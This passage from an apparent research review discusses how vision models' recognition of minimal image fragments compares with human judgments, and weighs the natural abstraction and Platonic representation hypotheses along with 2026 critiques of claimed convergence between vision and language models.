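People rated how likely each image was to contain each digit or object, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the models' confidence. The best models for both tasks had learned something about what images of each category look like, either in addition to learning how to separate the categories or instead of it. When two conventional networks disagreed, people usually saw neither object in the image. No model predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

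The ranking of the models depended on the images. On natural digits, conventional networks predicted human answers better than the model that did best overall. Agreement on ordinary pictures was therefore a poor guide to agreement on unfamiliar ones, which is another reason to use fragments.

Controversial stimuli rank models only relative to one another, so the top-ranked model may still differ greatly from people. They also can't reveal a cue that both models use and people don't, because the models won't disagree over it. Fragments and metamers can reveal such a cue because they compare each model with people directly. An experimenter could also combine the methods by searching for crops that one model classifies as a horse and another as a ship, then using people's answers to decide between the models.

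### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Two hypotheses predict that very different systems will come to represent the world in similar ways. John Wentworth set out one of them in a 2021 post, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. It combines three claims:

1. For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters to distant parts of the world.
2. These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
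3. Many kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a vast number of moving atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. If X stands for the details of one part of the world, Y for the details of a distant part and S for the summary, then

P(X, Y | S) = P(X | S) P(Y | S)

Once S is known, further details of X add no information about Y. Wentworth is interested in AI alignment, which would be easier if machines reliably learned the concepts people care about. He wrote that the tools for testing the hypothesis did not yet exist.

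The hypothesis doesn't directly predict anything about minimal fragments, because it concerns the concepts a system learns and not the evidence that triggers them. It may even give us reason to expect many different sufficient fragments, since information that matters in distant places is likely to leave traces in many places. One system could recognise a bicycle from its wheel and another from its handlebars, and the poor overlap between their smallest fragments would not count against the hypothesis.

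A failed exchange is more relevant, because a system that has learned the same natural abstraction should be able to use a fragment that carries real information about it. Persistent failure would count against the third claim if the display was fair and replicates could recognise the fragment. The experiments with 51 pixels do not meet these conditions. They also used classifiers with ten labels, and training on so few labels does little to make a classifier learn about the world in general.

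Agreement would not prove the hypothesis either. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose the categories that models learn from. Two models could acquire the same concept because both learned from human data, even if the physical world alone would not lead them to it. People also sometimes divide the world differently from one another, as speakers of different languages do with colours.

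### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one learns from images and another from text. They suggest three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

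A network represents each input as a list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists are neighbours. To compare two networks, the researchers find the k nearest neighbours of every input in each network and calculate

score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

Huh and colleagues scored the similarity of two networks by the share of a photograph's neighbours that they have in common, so two shared neighbours out of ten gives 0.2. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on more tasks were more alike. Language models also agreed more with vision models as they got better at predicting text. But the highest agreement between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this indicates strong or weak alignment.

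Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrow the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showing that some similarity scores rise with the size of the networks even when their representations are unrelated. Representing each input with a longer list of numbers produces more chance similarity. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report only the best pair. They correct for these effects by shuffling the inputs, so that each picture no longer goes with its own caption, and measuring how high the score gets by chance. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the networks still agreed to some extent about which inputs are neighbours.

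Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even this agreement is coarse. The original comparison used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so the nearest neighbour of a car might be any other vehicle. With 15 million pairs, the score between vision and language models for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. On the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models remained much more alike than pairs that mixed the two. The score between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, which suggests that the models agree about broad categories but not about finer distinctions within them.

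The trend with better language models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent ones did not continue the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although they partly continued it on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that sharing neighbours is a weak criterion, and that the training procedure and objective determine which stricter criteria separately trained models meet. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) describes a way to select individual images that raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models.

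The Platonic hypothesis also doesn't directly cover minimal fragments. It is about how networks arrange whole inputs, and two networks could arrange whole photographs identically but respond differently once most of the pixels are grey. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems that perform many tasks and receive enough information. A minimal fragment contains as little information as possible, and a network trained only on CIFAR-10 performs a single task, for which it may use shortcuts.

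If convergence also extends to partial inputs, the hypothesis predicts that larger and more general models should be better at recognising one another's smallest sufficient fragments. If the models agree mostly on broad categories, recognition should succeed more often with labels such as "animal" and "vehicle" than with labels such as "spaniel" and "terrier". An experimenter could test both predictions by exchanging crops among small and large vision models and scoring each answer by both its broad category and its exact label. Models could become more like one another without becoming more like people, so adding people as another group of observers would show whether the models are also converging on human concepts.
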